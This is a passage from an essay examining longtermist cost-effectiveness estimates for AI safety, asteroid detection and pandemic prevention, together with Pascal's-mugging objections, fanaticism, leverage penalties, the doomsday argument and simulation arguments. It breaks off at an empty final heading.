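For AI, they use the cautious inputs described earlier: a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which $1 billion would reduce by one hundredth of its value, so Δp is 10^-5 for the full $1 billion. If the effect is proportional to the money spent, $100 reduces the risk by a ten-millionth as much, or 10^-12. Multiplying by their main estimate of 10^24 future lives gives a trillion lives per $100. Their low estimate of 10^18 gives a million lives, and their restricted estimate of 10^14 gives 100. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what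 $100 spent on the bednets achieves.

Assuming proportionality would overstate the effect of a small donation if $100 by itself achieved nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider this possible but think diminishing returns are more likely, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. They also note that organisations working on these risks accept donations of any size.

The two AI inputs are not equally well supported. Expert opinion gives some backing to the 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill cite two median estimates of 5%, fifty times their own figure. One comes from a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2018, on the existential risk from human-level AI. The other comes from a 2008 poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, though they point out that people who choose to work on such risks are likely to rate them highly.

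They cite no survey or study for the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. The estimate is their own judgment, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

Both inputs are also assumptions of 2021. At that time, they wrote, the only major foundation with a key focus on AI safety and policy was Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on them. A billion dollars would have covered that spending for more than 30 years. Part of the reason to expect so much from the money was that so little had gone into the field, so anyone repeating the calculation today should estimate both inputs again. (These are the working paper's figures. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the 2025 Oxford University Press volume edited by Greaves and colleagues.)

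### What asteroids add

Asteroids allow a more careful calculation because astronomers can count them. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. In 99% of the sky, it had also found every asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of these 10-kilometre asteroids has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that if astronomers saw one coming, efforts to deflect it and stockpile food would cut that chance by a twentieth. They take these figures from Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, a report that builds directly on Matheny's work. On these assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10^-16 per $100.

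Finding the remaining large asteroids would be much less cost-effective, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. Multiplying the 1 in 150 million chance of an impact by 1% and then by 5% gives a Δp of about 1 in 300 billion for the whole programme.

The table shows the results for each $100, including their estimate for spending on healthcare systems to prevent pandemics.

| Use of $100 | Δp | Lives if N = 10^24 | Lives if N = 10^18 | Lives if N = 10^14 |
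|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Spaceguard Survey (past spending) | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Pandemic prevention | 2 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

If the future holds 10^18 lives or more, every option in the table does better than the 0.025 lives that bednets save. If it holds 10^14, only AI safety and the Spaceguard Survey do, and most of the survey's money has already been spent. Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their case succeeds even on this restricted estimate. Of the options still open in the table, only AI safety supports that claim, and it has the weakest evidence.

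The asteroid cases also show how much careful estimates of Δp can vary. With 10^14 future lives, Matheny's figures give $400 per life saved, ten times better than bednets. Newberry's inputs for the remaining asteroids give more than $3 million per life, hundreds of times worse than bednets. Matheny's estimate is for a deflection system and Newberry's is for a search, and by 2021 astronomers had found most of the large asteroids. Even so, the results differ by a factor of about 9,000 for a danger that scientists understand far better than AI.

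### Inputs on which AI safety loses

Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which their argument fails for AI. Suppose N is only 10^14, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Then Δp is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10, for the whole billion. Each $100 does as much good as saving 0.001 lives, while $100 spent on bednets does 25 times as much.

They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable, though they acknowledge that this is contentious. The value of $100 falls below the bednet figure only when several inputs are pessimistic at once. If we keep their 0.1% risk and lower only the effect of the money, each $100 is worth 0.1 lives, still four times the bednet figure. If we lower only the risk, it is worth one life. If we keep both pessimistic inputs but use 10^24 future lives, it is worth ten million lives.

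All three pessimistic views are hard to hold together, because a 0.001% risk from AI is hard to defend given surveys with a median of 5%. It is easier to imagine that $1 billion might achieve only a thousandth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume, because nobody has measured the effect of such spending. That change alone doesn't reverse the result, but it removes most of the margin on the restricted estimate.

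The spending might also backfire. Suppose $1 billion has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk by 10^-5 and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net Δp is then 2 × 10^-8, and with N at 10^14 each $100 saves 0.2 lives in expectation, eight times as many as bednets. If the two chances are swapped, the spending does equal expected harm. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. That seems fair as a general judgment, but a donor would still need to know which projects are more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, when the two chances may differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

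Greaves and MacAskill have a fallback argument in case no current project does more good than bednets. A society could pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Either could have a high expected value if later donors and governments act on what they learn. Someone who rejects strong longtermism because we can't affect the far future would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile action exists now and that none will turn up later.

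All of these calculations apply to the next dollar spent, and returns could be high on the first billion dollars but low on the hundredth billion. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted 10% of its output to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open whether society should invest far more in these projects.

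## Why critics called the argument a Pascal's mugging

Most arguments about the danger of AI depend on the danger being fairly likely. If someone shows that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million instead of one in ten, most of the reason to worry is gone. In Bostrom's calculation, evidence about the size of the chance makes almost no difference to what one should do, as long as the chance isn't zero. In his example with digital minds, cutting existential risk by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^30 lives in expectation. If a sceptic proves that the true reduction is a million times smaller, it is still worth 10^24 lives, more than a hundred trillion times the number of people alive today. Pascal's mugger had the same advantage, because he could answer any doubt with a larger promise.

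The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the comparison to a wide audience in August 2015, in a Vox article about a conference of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints the main passages. When Matthews doubted that anyone could do much about AI risk, people often answered that even a very small chance of success beats fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people are at stake. He replied that this logic could defend almost anything. If a wizard says that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell, then by the same logic you should pay even if the chance that he is right is about one in 10^20, because you save 10^32 lives in expectation.

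The charge of Pascal's mugging combines three objections that need different answers: the odds are too small to act on, nobody knows the odds, and the reasoning permits neglecting or even harming people alive now.

### Advocates who disowned the argument

Some people in the field replied that Matthews had criticized the wrong target. The forum post *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* granted that he was reasonable to see a Pascal's mugging in what conference-goers had told him, but objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, had "thoroughly disendorsed" such reasoning years before.

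MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* quotes a 2013 statement by Yudkowsky, its senior researcher: "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". He argued, partly on practical grounds, that several new technologies could each decide the fate of the world, so anyone worrying about something with only a tiny chance of mattering should be able to find something more likely to matter with equally high stakes.

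MIRI replied in 2015 that it considered a catastrophe from misaligned AI highly probable if nobody acted. It said it would move to other projects if it thought the danger very unlikely, and it did not ask anyone to donate "just in case". Bostrom had told the conference that an individual had a "low" probability of making a difference, which Matthews and others took to mean that the danger itself was speculative. When MIRI checked, Bostrom explained that he meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

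This position made MIRI's case depend on evidence about AI, and MIRI accepted that people who disagreed about where the field was heading should work on something else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly concludes that doubts about whether AI will cause a catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. This reasoning has force against MIRI's version of the argument, but in Bostrom's digital example, doubt would have to divide the probability by 10^21 before saving a billion people had the higher expected value.

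A high probability of catastrophe also doesn't show that a given donation has a decent chance of preventing one, as Thornley's story of the coin and the stranger illustrates. Yudkowsky had addressed this point in 2013, arguing that if a large effort must either succeed or fail, each extra dollar can add only a tiny amount to its chance of success, and that this isn't Pascalian. In his view, it would be Pascal's Wager only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working and someone used the size of the payoff to end discussion.

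### Odds too small to act on

Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism "one of the most plausible ways" in which their argument might fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Greaves and MacAskill accept that saving the thousand seems at least permissible.

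They reply that, for society, the real odds aren't so extreme. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against much smaller risks, such as the roughly one-in-a-million risk of death from cycling 35 miles or driving 500, and this isn't considered fanatical.

On the same figures, a single donor giving $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. (The paper's text has $10 billion here instead of $1 billion, which would give one in 100 billion.) The nearest everyday example Greaves and MacAskill find is fastening a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that this may not be why people do it. The same $10,000 would save two or three lives if spent on bednets, but has a 99.99999999%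 chance of averting no catastrophe if spent on AI safety.

They are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about the donor, since psychologists have found that people handle very low probabilities badly. There is also reason to doubt that the two cases can have different answers, because a billion dollars is 100,000 donations of $10,000. If every donor may refuse because the chance of success is too low, then together they may refuse to do what seems plainly sensible for society.

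The helmet comparison is imperfect because a cyclist's risks add up. Someone who cycles 35 miles a week for 50 years takes the one-in-a-million risk 2,600 times, for a total risk of about 1 in 400. That is worth guarding against even for a person who would ignore a one-in-a-million risk taken once. A single billion spent on AI isn't one of a long series of similar precautions, although it might be in a society that guards against many different disasters.

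Greaves and MacAskill also suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great, and they cite a puzzle from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade multiplies the extra years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so refusing seems timid. After 50,000 trades your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21, and you die that night. On a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is acceptable. On a timid theory, you may refuse some trade however much you stand to gain. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than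 B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas show that on a timid theory, which action is best may depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can influence. Wilkinson considers strange implications like this reason enough to accept fanaticism.

Recklessness should trouble anyone who uses it to defend AI safety because, given minimal further assumptions, a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that we can't be completely certain that infinite value is out of reach, so anyone who accepts such a theory should in practice look for slight differences in the probability that various actions will produce it. Saving 10^52 lives would then matter only insofar as it might help produce infinite value.

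In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's tickets by arguing that we can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational, as people did for most of history. This lets us refuse the last trade, but a donor still wouldn't know whether the theory works for a probability of one in ten billion.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, offers the most thorough recent argument against fanaticism. The argument uses a lottery whose prizes are numbers of happy lives. Every prize is finite, but there is no largest one, and the expected value is infinite. Whatever prize she draws, a fanatic who maximises expected value would rather exchange it for a ticket in a second, similar lottery with slightly worse prizes, because any finite prize is worth less to her than an infinite expectation.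 Her preferences therefore lead her to the second lottery, which she knew before the draw was worse than the first. Tarsney concludes that thoroughgoing fanaticism is irrational.

Critics could avoid fanaticism by ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, but that wouldn't let them dismiss every tiny reduction in existential risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a donation lowers it to 9.99999999%. Extinction and survival both remain far above any sensible threshold, so the rule ignores neither and the donation keeps its full expected value. To discount it, a critic would have to ignore small changes in probability. Tarsney shows that, on weak assumptions, any general rule of this kind produces cycles, in which one prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A low enough threshold makes the cycles very long and therefore easier to tolerate, but he still considers them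 a serious drawback.

He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots. But he also thinks people who dislike long shots will often, though not always, still choose the option with the highest expected value, because so much else about the world is uncertain whatever they do. His view allows a donor to prefer bednets in some cases, but it doesn't show that a donor who prefers AI safety has been tricked.

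All of these difficulties arise because the probability of success is so small. If a $10,000 donation had a one-in-ten chance of preventing extinction, nobody would call the argument for it a Pascal's mugging.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Matthews had a second objection, which Scott Alexander quotes in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). A donation to an AI risk charity might cut the odds of doom by 10^-17, or by only 10^-65. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the donation would save an expected 10^35 lives in the first case and a ten-trillionth of a life in the second. The argument works only if we can tell such cases apart, and Matthews had no faith that anyone understands the risks that precisely.

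He is surely right that nobody knows the size of the effect. But someone who maximises expected value can give each figure some credence and take the weighted average. At even odds the donation saves 5 × 10^34 lives in expectation, and to bring that below one life she would have to give the larger figure a credence of less than one in 10^35. The highest estimate she takes at all seriously determines the result, just as the largest scenario determines the expected number of future lives. The calculation gives a huge answer even though nobody knows the size of the effect, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

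A donor may not know whether her donation would raise or lower the risk. To expect it to help, she needs some reason to think it is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it by the same amount. It is hard to imagine what that reason could be for an effect of 10^-17.

Vaden Masrani, co-host of the podcast *Increments*, developed the complaint in an essay of late 2020. He was responding to a draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a philanthropist named Shivani has $10,000 to give and the future holds 10^15 lives. The draft estimated that the money would save about three lives from malaria, do as much good as saving 100 lives if spent on improving a possible future world government, and do as much good as saving 100,000 if given to AI safety. Masrani objected that the malaria figure rests on careful measurement and the others on invented numbers. He argued that without data to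 constrain the numbers, an author can always adjust them to favour a preferred cause. Someone could even defeat the case for reducing existential risk by inventing a class of "super x-risks" with still higher stakes.

Masrani adds that Shivani could have left her money with the malaria charity if the draft had assumed only ten trillion future people. This is true if the alternative is the world-government grant, which would then save one life to the charity's three, but AI safety would still save 1,000. The malaria charity would save more lives than AI safety only if the number of future people, N, were below about 30 billion, roughly four times the present population. The author therefore has less freedom to change the result by choosing N than Masrani suggests. There is much more room to adjust the estimate of how the money affects the risk, because there are no measurements to base it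 on.

Masrani also argues that the expected size of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no single correct way to count them. For example, an infinite row of black and white balls can look half black or two-thirds black, depending on how the balls are arranged. This shows that we can't get probabilities by counting futures, but Greaves and MacAskill don't try to. They judge the likelihood of a few broad scenarios, including a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of. Masrani's better objection is that these judgements have so little support.

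Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with this objection. As they describe it, the argument may amount to little more than an assertion that their own probabilities support it. They reply that a set of probabilities can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it, and they think the sets under which strong longtermism fails are unreasonable in this way. They acknowledge that others disagree, and they list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case.

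*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes a stricter test for when an expected number of lives should sway us. It requires us to be confident of bounds on both the probability and the impact, and to look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as high or higher. Looking for these other hypotheses is a good defence against Masrani's super-risks and against the wizard. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes, but it loses its special claim once we compare it with all the others that someone could invent as easily.

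This complaint would be much weaker if the probabilities were large, even if they were still guesses. Suppose we knew only that $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. Even at the low end, the money would in expectation save eight million people now alive, at $125 each, so the decision would no longer depend on which guess was right.

### Neglect of people alive now

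In the booklet *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, the philosopher Émile Torres asks readers to imagine two buttons. The first saves a billion people from electrocution, and the second makes an existential catastrophe less likely, but only by a "barely noticeable" amount. Torres writes that, for Bostrom, the second is obviously the one to push, and anyone who doesn't push it is a moral monster.

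Torres describes the implication of Bostrom's numbers correctly if Bostrom uses his figure for digital lives. But if he uses his figure for a future confined to Earth, he should save the billion people unless the second button cuts the risk by more than one in ten million.

One reply is that Bostrom offered his maxipok rule only as a guide to priorities among altruistic aims. This addresses the objection that the rule would let us break promises or kill people for a slight gain in safety, but not the button example, because saving a billion strangers is also an altruistic aim.

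Torres also objects to Bostrom's tone. The booklet's title comes from a passage in which Bostrom calls the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Elsewhere he describes a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* complains that Torres quotes this line without the next one, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps take the same moral attitude to the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe, and regard both as unimaginably bad. The omitted sentence makes him sound much less callous, but it doesn't change the ranking, because multiplying by the number of future lives at stake still makes an existential catastrophe far worse.

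In *Response to Torres the case against longtermism* (2021), Haydn Belfield accepted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer versions of longtermism escape them. The newer versions escape only some of them. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^16 lives. Their arithmetic therefore also favours the second button, but they add limits on what it can justify.

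Their central comparison counts only the far-future benefits that society can get without doing net harm in the near future. Their claim about what we ought to do, as opposed to what would be best, covers only choices that violate no serious moral constraint. They also ask whether their view could excuse the guillotine if the French Revolution led to a more liberal world. They answer that constraints against atrocities are close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to achieve similar long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

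Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses figures from the literature on existential risk to show how an agent without such limits gets into trouble. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. The local brewery is developing a vaccine, but it will lose its electricity unless it sells one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but the pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys it.

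The stranger then warns Balfour that the future will mug him for the rest of his life. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, its bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive. One choice must carry slightly less risk, and that difference will outweigh everything else about his shopping. The same reasoning might even require him to commit murder. Moral constraints rule out the murder, but they don't determine which shop he should choose, so that part of his problem remains.

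Moral constraints against harming people also do little to prevent neglecting them. A donor who moves $10,000 from bednets to AI safety violates nobody's rights, even though two or three people die whom she could have saved. Some philosophers hold that a minute chance of benefit to each of a great many people can never outweigh one person's life. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view would also excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one soldier made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that this difference may matter.

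In AI policy, critics who complain of neglect mostly mean that present problems get too little attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues against focusing solely on artificial general intelligence, because debates about extreme scenarios crowd out the governance of systems already in use. This criticism applies whether advocates consider the extreme scenarios likely or emphasize them only because the stakes are enormous.

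Masrani's version is more sweeping. In the draft he read, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions we can often "simply ignore" their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. He pointed out there will always be a next thousand years, so every generation could use the same excuse for neglecting suffering. Greaves and MacAskill are more careful in the 2021 paper, where they say that their claims are only comparative and that the good we can do in the near future is not small in itself. They also don't defend unlimited neglect, since they are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its output on the long term. But they base this limit on diminishing returns, not on any special claim living people have on us.

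This complaint grows stronger as the probabilities rise. Suppose a policy would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but kill a billion people today. With 10^16 future lives at stake, it would save 10^14 lives in expectation, a hundred thousand times as many as it would end. People act on one-in-a-hundred chances all the time, so this isn't a Pascal's mugging. Those who still think the policy is wrong must object to something other than the small probability. They might deny that possible people count as much as actual ones, or that a large enough benefit can justify any sacrifice.

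## Whether the probability should shrink as the number grows

The calculations so far treat the size of the future and the effect of an action as independent. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, use the same Δp for $100 of AI safety spending whether N is 10^14 or 10^24, so the expected benefit rises from 100 lives to a trillion. If the chance of influencing N lives is instead proportional to 1/N, a future 10^10 times as large comes with a Δp that is 10^10 times smaller, and the expected benefit stays at 100 lives. If the chance falls faster than 1/N, the expected benefit shrinks as the future gets larger.

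A rule like this would also justify refusing Pascal's mugger, because each larger promise would be proportionately harder to believe. The rule changes a donor's beliefs but still lets her maximize expected value, unlike the theories that let her refuse long shots. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers this the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. The post concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking and that strong evidence could overcome the initial doubt. The rule also needs a justification, since wanting to keep one's wallet is no reason to think a probability is low.

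### Short descriptions of huge numbers

One reason to doubt the mugger is that his story is complicated. A standard way to quantify this doubt is to halve the initial ("prior") probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its shortest description. A 20-bit hypothesis then starts at about one in a million. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2007 post that this penalty is too weak, because a very short description can specify a very large number.

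A googolplex, 10^(10^100), can be written in a few symbols, but the mugger's story would have to be more than 10^100 bits long for its complexity to cancel a promise of that many lives. A promise of 10^100 lives is much easier to dismiss, because cancelling it takes only 332 bits, and a full account of the mugger, his powers and the universe he comes from could well be that long.

Several readers replied that the mugger might just as easily kill people if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answered that nothing guarantees an exact balance, and with numbers this large the slightest imbalance outweighs everything else. The problem also arises without a mugger. If the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the expected value of an action, summed over all hypotheses, does not converge. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI built to reason this way because,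 unlike a person, it would not dismiss the mugger.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, complained that Bostrom's dialogue uses numbers too small to raise this problem. Bostrom's mugger promises 10^18 happy days, and Yudkowsky would put the chance that a stranger has the power to deliver them below one in 10^18. The estimates of future lives are also tiny compared with a googolplex. But complexity gives little reason to doubt them, because a future of 10^50 lives requires only known physics and a civilisation that spreads and lasts.

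### Hanson's penalty

In the comments on the 2007 post, Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt, which is that one person is unlikely to be able to affect so many others. At most one of X people can decide the fate of them all, so a person picked at random has at most a one in X chance of having that power. Multiplying that chance by X lives gives an expected benefit of at most one life, however large X is.

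Yudkowsky later called this a "leverage penalty" and loosened it slightly to allow for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome and up to ten such decisions in each person's life. The chance of saving X lives is then at most 100/X, so the expected benefit is at most 100 lives.

One reader pointed out that the original version doesn't cover a mugger who threatens to create an even larger number of pigs on a factory farm. Pigs don't make decisions of this kind, so their number doesn't show that deciders are rare. In 2013, Yudkowsky answered by counting every point in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person, since very few points can have a unique influence on a vast number of others.

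He also thought the penalty had to be combined with the one for complexity. If the chance of saving X lives were exactly 1/X for every X, each possible number would add one expected life to the value of paying, and the sum would still be infinite.

### Disbelieving the evidence

*Pascal's Muggle* is mostly about the drawbacks of the penalty. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and a passer-by refuses because she puts the chance of having so much influence at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. She accepts that he has remarkable powers but still can't believe his offer, because overcoming such odds would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence and her brain processes only about a million bits a second from her eyes.

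A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Since people today could prevent that by wiping themselves out, they would have influence over a googolplex lives, so she has to reject the equations. Physicists don't normally test a theory by asking how many people it would allow to exist, and it is hard to see why they should.

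Yudkowsky found a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if not. The passer-by should then raise the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/X to 10^9/X, which makes the expected benefit a billion lives. X cancels out, so she should pay whether the mugger promised a googolplex lives or far more.

This gives sensible behaviour, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone handing over money while almost certain it would do nothing. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original odds had been badly wrong. He knew of no better rule than the two penalties together, though he still called the problem "wide-open".

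### Being early

Yudkowsky denies that the penalty undermines work on existential risk. For a rough calculation, he supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10^11 humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around the room, because so few of those 10^80 centuries would contain experiences like ours. If the future held 10^40 people, we would be in the first 10^-29 fraction of them, and about 96 bits would be enough.

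Looking around the room is good evidence that we live on Earth in the early twenty-first century, but it doesn't tell us how many people will come after us. A large share of all people have experiences like ours if humanity dies out soon, but almost none do if 10^40 people follow, so our experiences seem to be evidence for the short future. A reader of the 2007 post noticed this and said that Hanson's penalty amounts to accepting the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s.

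The doomsday argument treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Suppose we start with a 1% probability that 10^16 people will live in total and a 99% probability that only 2 × 10^11 will. The chance of being among the first 10^11 is 10^-5 in the large case and one half in the small case. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the large case falls to

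(0.01 × 10^-5) ÷ (0.01 × 10^-5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2 × 10^-7

This adjustment cuts the large case's contribution to the expected total by a factor of 50,000, from 0.01 × 10^16 = 10^14 lives to about 2 × 10^9. The small case still has 10^11 lives to come, so it now contributes about fifty times as much as the large one.

If we repeat the calculation with a 1% prior on 10^40 people, the probability falls to about 2 × 10^-31, and the contribution to the expected number of lives is again 2 × 10^9. The doomsday argument therefore multiplies the probability of a large future by a factor proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people in it.

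The argument lowers our chance of preventing a catastrophe that would keep the total number of people who ever live small, so it doesn't necessarily make prevention more urgent. An action that raised the prior probability of the large future from 1% to 2% would raise the adjusted probability only from about two in ten million to four in ten million.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion without choosing any prior. He assumed with 95% confidence that we aren't living in the first or last 2.5% of our species' history. Since *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, he calculated that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. If we apply the same rule to births, the upper limit is about 4 × 10^12 people in total, which is 1/2,500 of 10^16.

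*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reports that most analyses agree that the total number of people who will ever live is probably not vastly greater than our own place in the birth order. It also notes that the same person can apply the argument to both *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*, and that the argument doesn't settle which group to use. The choice of group matters a great deal for the largest estimates, which count digital minds. If those minds are too unlike us to belong to the same group as us, our early birth is no evidence about how many of them there will be.

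### The self-indication assumption

A popular reply to the doomsday argument is that our existence is evidence of a large population. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Olum (2000) focuses on this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

In the example above, we multiply each prior by its total population, which gives 10^14 for the large case and about 2 × 10^11 for the small one. Then we multiply by the chance of being among the first 10^11 people:

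- Large: 10^14 × 10^-5 = 10^9
- Small: 2 × 10^11 × 0.5 ≈ 10^11

More exactly, the ratio is 1 to 99, as it was at the start, so the large case again has a probability of 1% and contributes 10^14 lives.

Bostrom objects that the self-indication assumption would let philosophers settle scientific questions without experiments. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced between two cosmological theories, and one predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption would tell physicists to cancel their experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for the assumption and finds them all flawed or inconclusive. Rejecting the assumption doesn't require accepting that doom is imminent. Bostrom rejects both, as *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis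 using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) points out.

Accepting self-indication doesn't guarantee a long future either. Katja Grace argues that it brings back a gloomy forecast once we ask why we see no alien civilisations. Either few planets reach our stage, or many do and almost none get much further. Self-indication favours the second explanation, in which the main obstacle is still ahead, because it implies more observers like us. Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) reformulates the doomsday argument so that it gives the same answer with or without self-indication, and estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century.

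This debate is far from settled, and someone who averages over the competing views will still expect an enormous future. If she gives self-sampling and self-indication equal probability, the large case contributes about 5 × 10^13 lives, half the original figure. She would have to be almost certain that self-indication is wrong to bring the contribution down to near 2 × 10^9.

### Simulated people

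Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that if later civilisations run vast numbers of conscious digital minds, some of those minds may live in simulations of planets like ours and believe that they are on Earth before space settlement. They could far outnumber the people on the real Earth, so we may well be among them. Their worlds would probably be short-lived, because simulating a galactic civilisation takes far more computing power than simulating one planet for a few decades. Helping somebody today therefore works even if we are in a simulation, whereas trying to shape the far future works only on a real Earth.

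Tomasik compares the two kinds of help with a formula:

far-future value ÷ near-term value = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

Here E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, and N is the amount in the whole future. F is the share of future experience that takes place on simulated planets like ours. T is how much more a year of future experience matters, since digital minds might have more intense feelings that are easier to influence. D is a discount for how hard it is to have a reliable effect so far ahead.

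If F is zero, the ratio grows with N without limit. If F is much larger than E/N, the ratio is close to T × D ÷ F, and adding more future people barely changes it. Tomasik's rough guesses are 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F. On those guesses, far-future work is ten million times as valuable as near-term help. Without the simulations, and with E/N at 10^-30, it would be 10^31 times as valuable. The simulations therefore reduce the ratio by 24 orders of magnitude, but far-future work is still much more valuable. Tomasik adds that people who want to prevent extinction might use a milder discount than his, because later generations are less likely to undo survival than a change in values. If D is 0.1, the ratio is a billion.

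A longtermist could answer that we should act as though we aren't in a simulation, because we might not be, and if we aren't, our influence is very great. Tomasik replies that when you decide, every copy of you with the same thoughts and experiences decides the same way. If there are astronomically many copies, a kindness to a neighbour happens that many times. His argument therefore needs only a modest probability of simulation, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%. But it requires you to count what all your copies do. Someone who counts only her own effects can still act as though she is one of the few people on the real Earth.

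There also have to be many simulations, and the simulated people have to be conscious. Harris notes in a summary of Teruji Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* that this kind of reasoning is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest. If computers can't be conscious, F is zero, and Tomasik's argument doesn't reduce the estimate of 10^36 biological people in the Milky Way.

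### Grilo and Chappell

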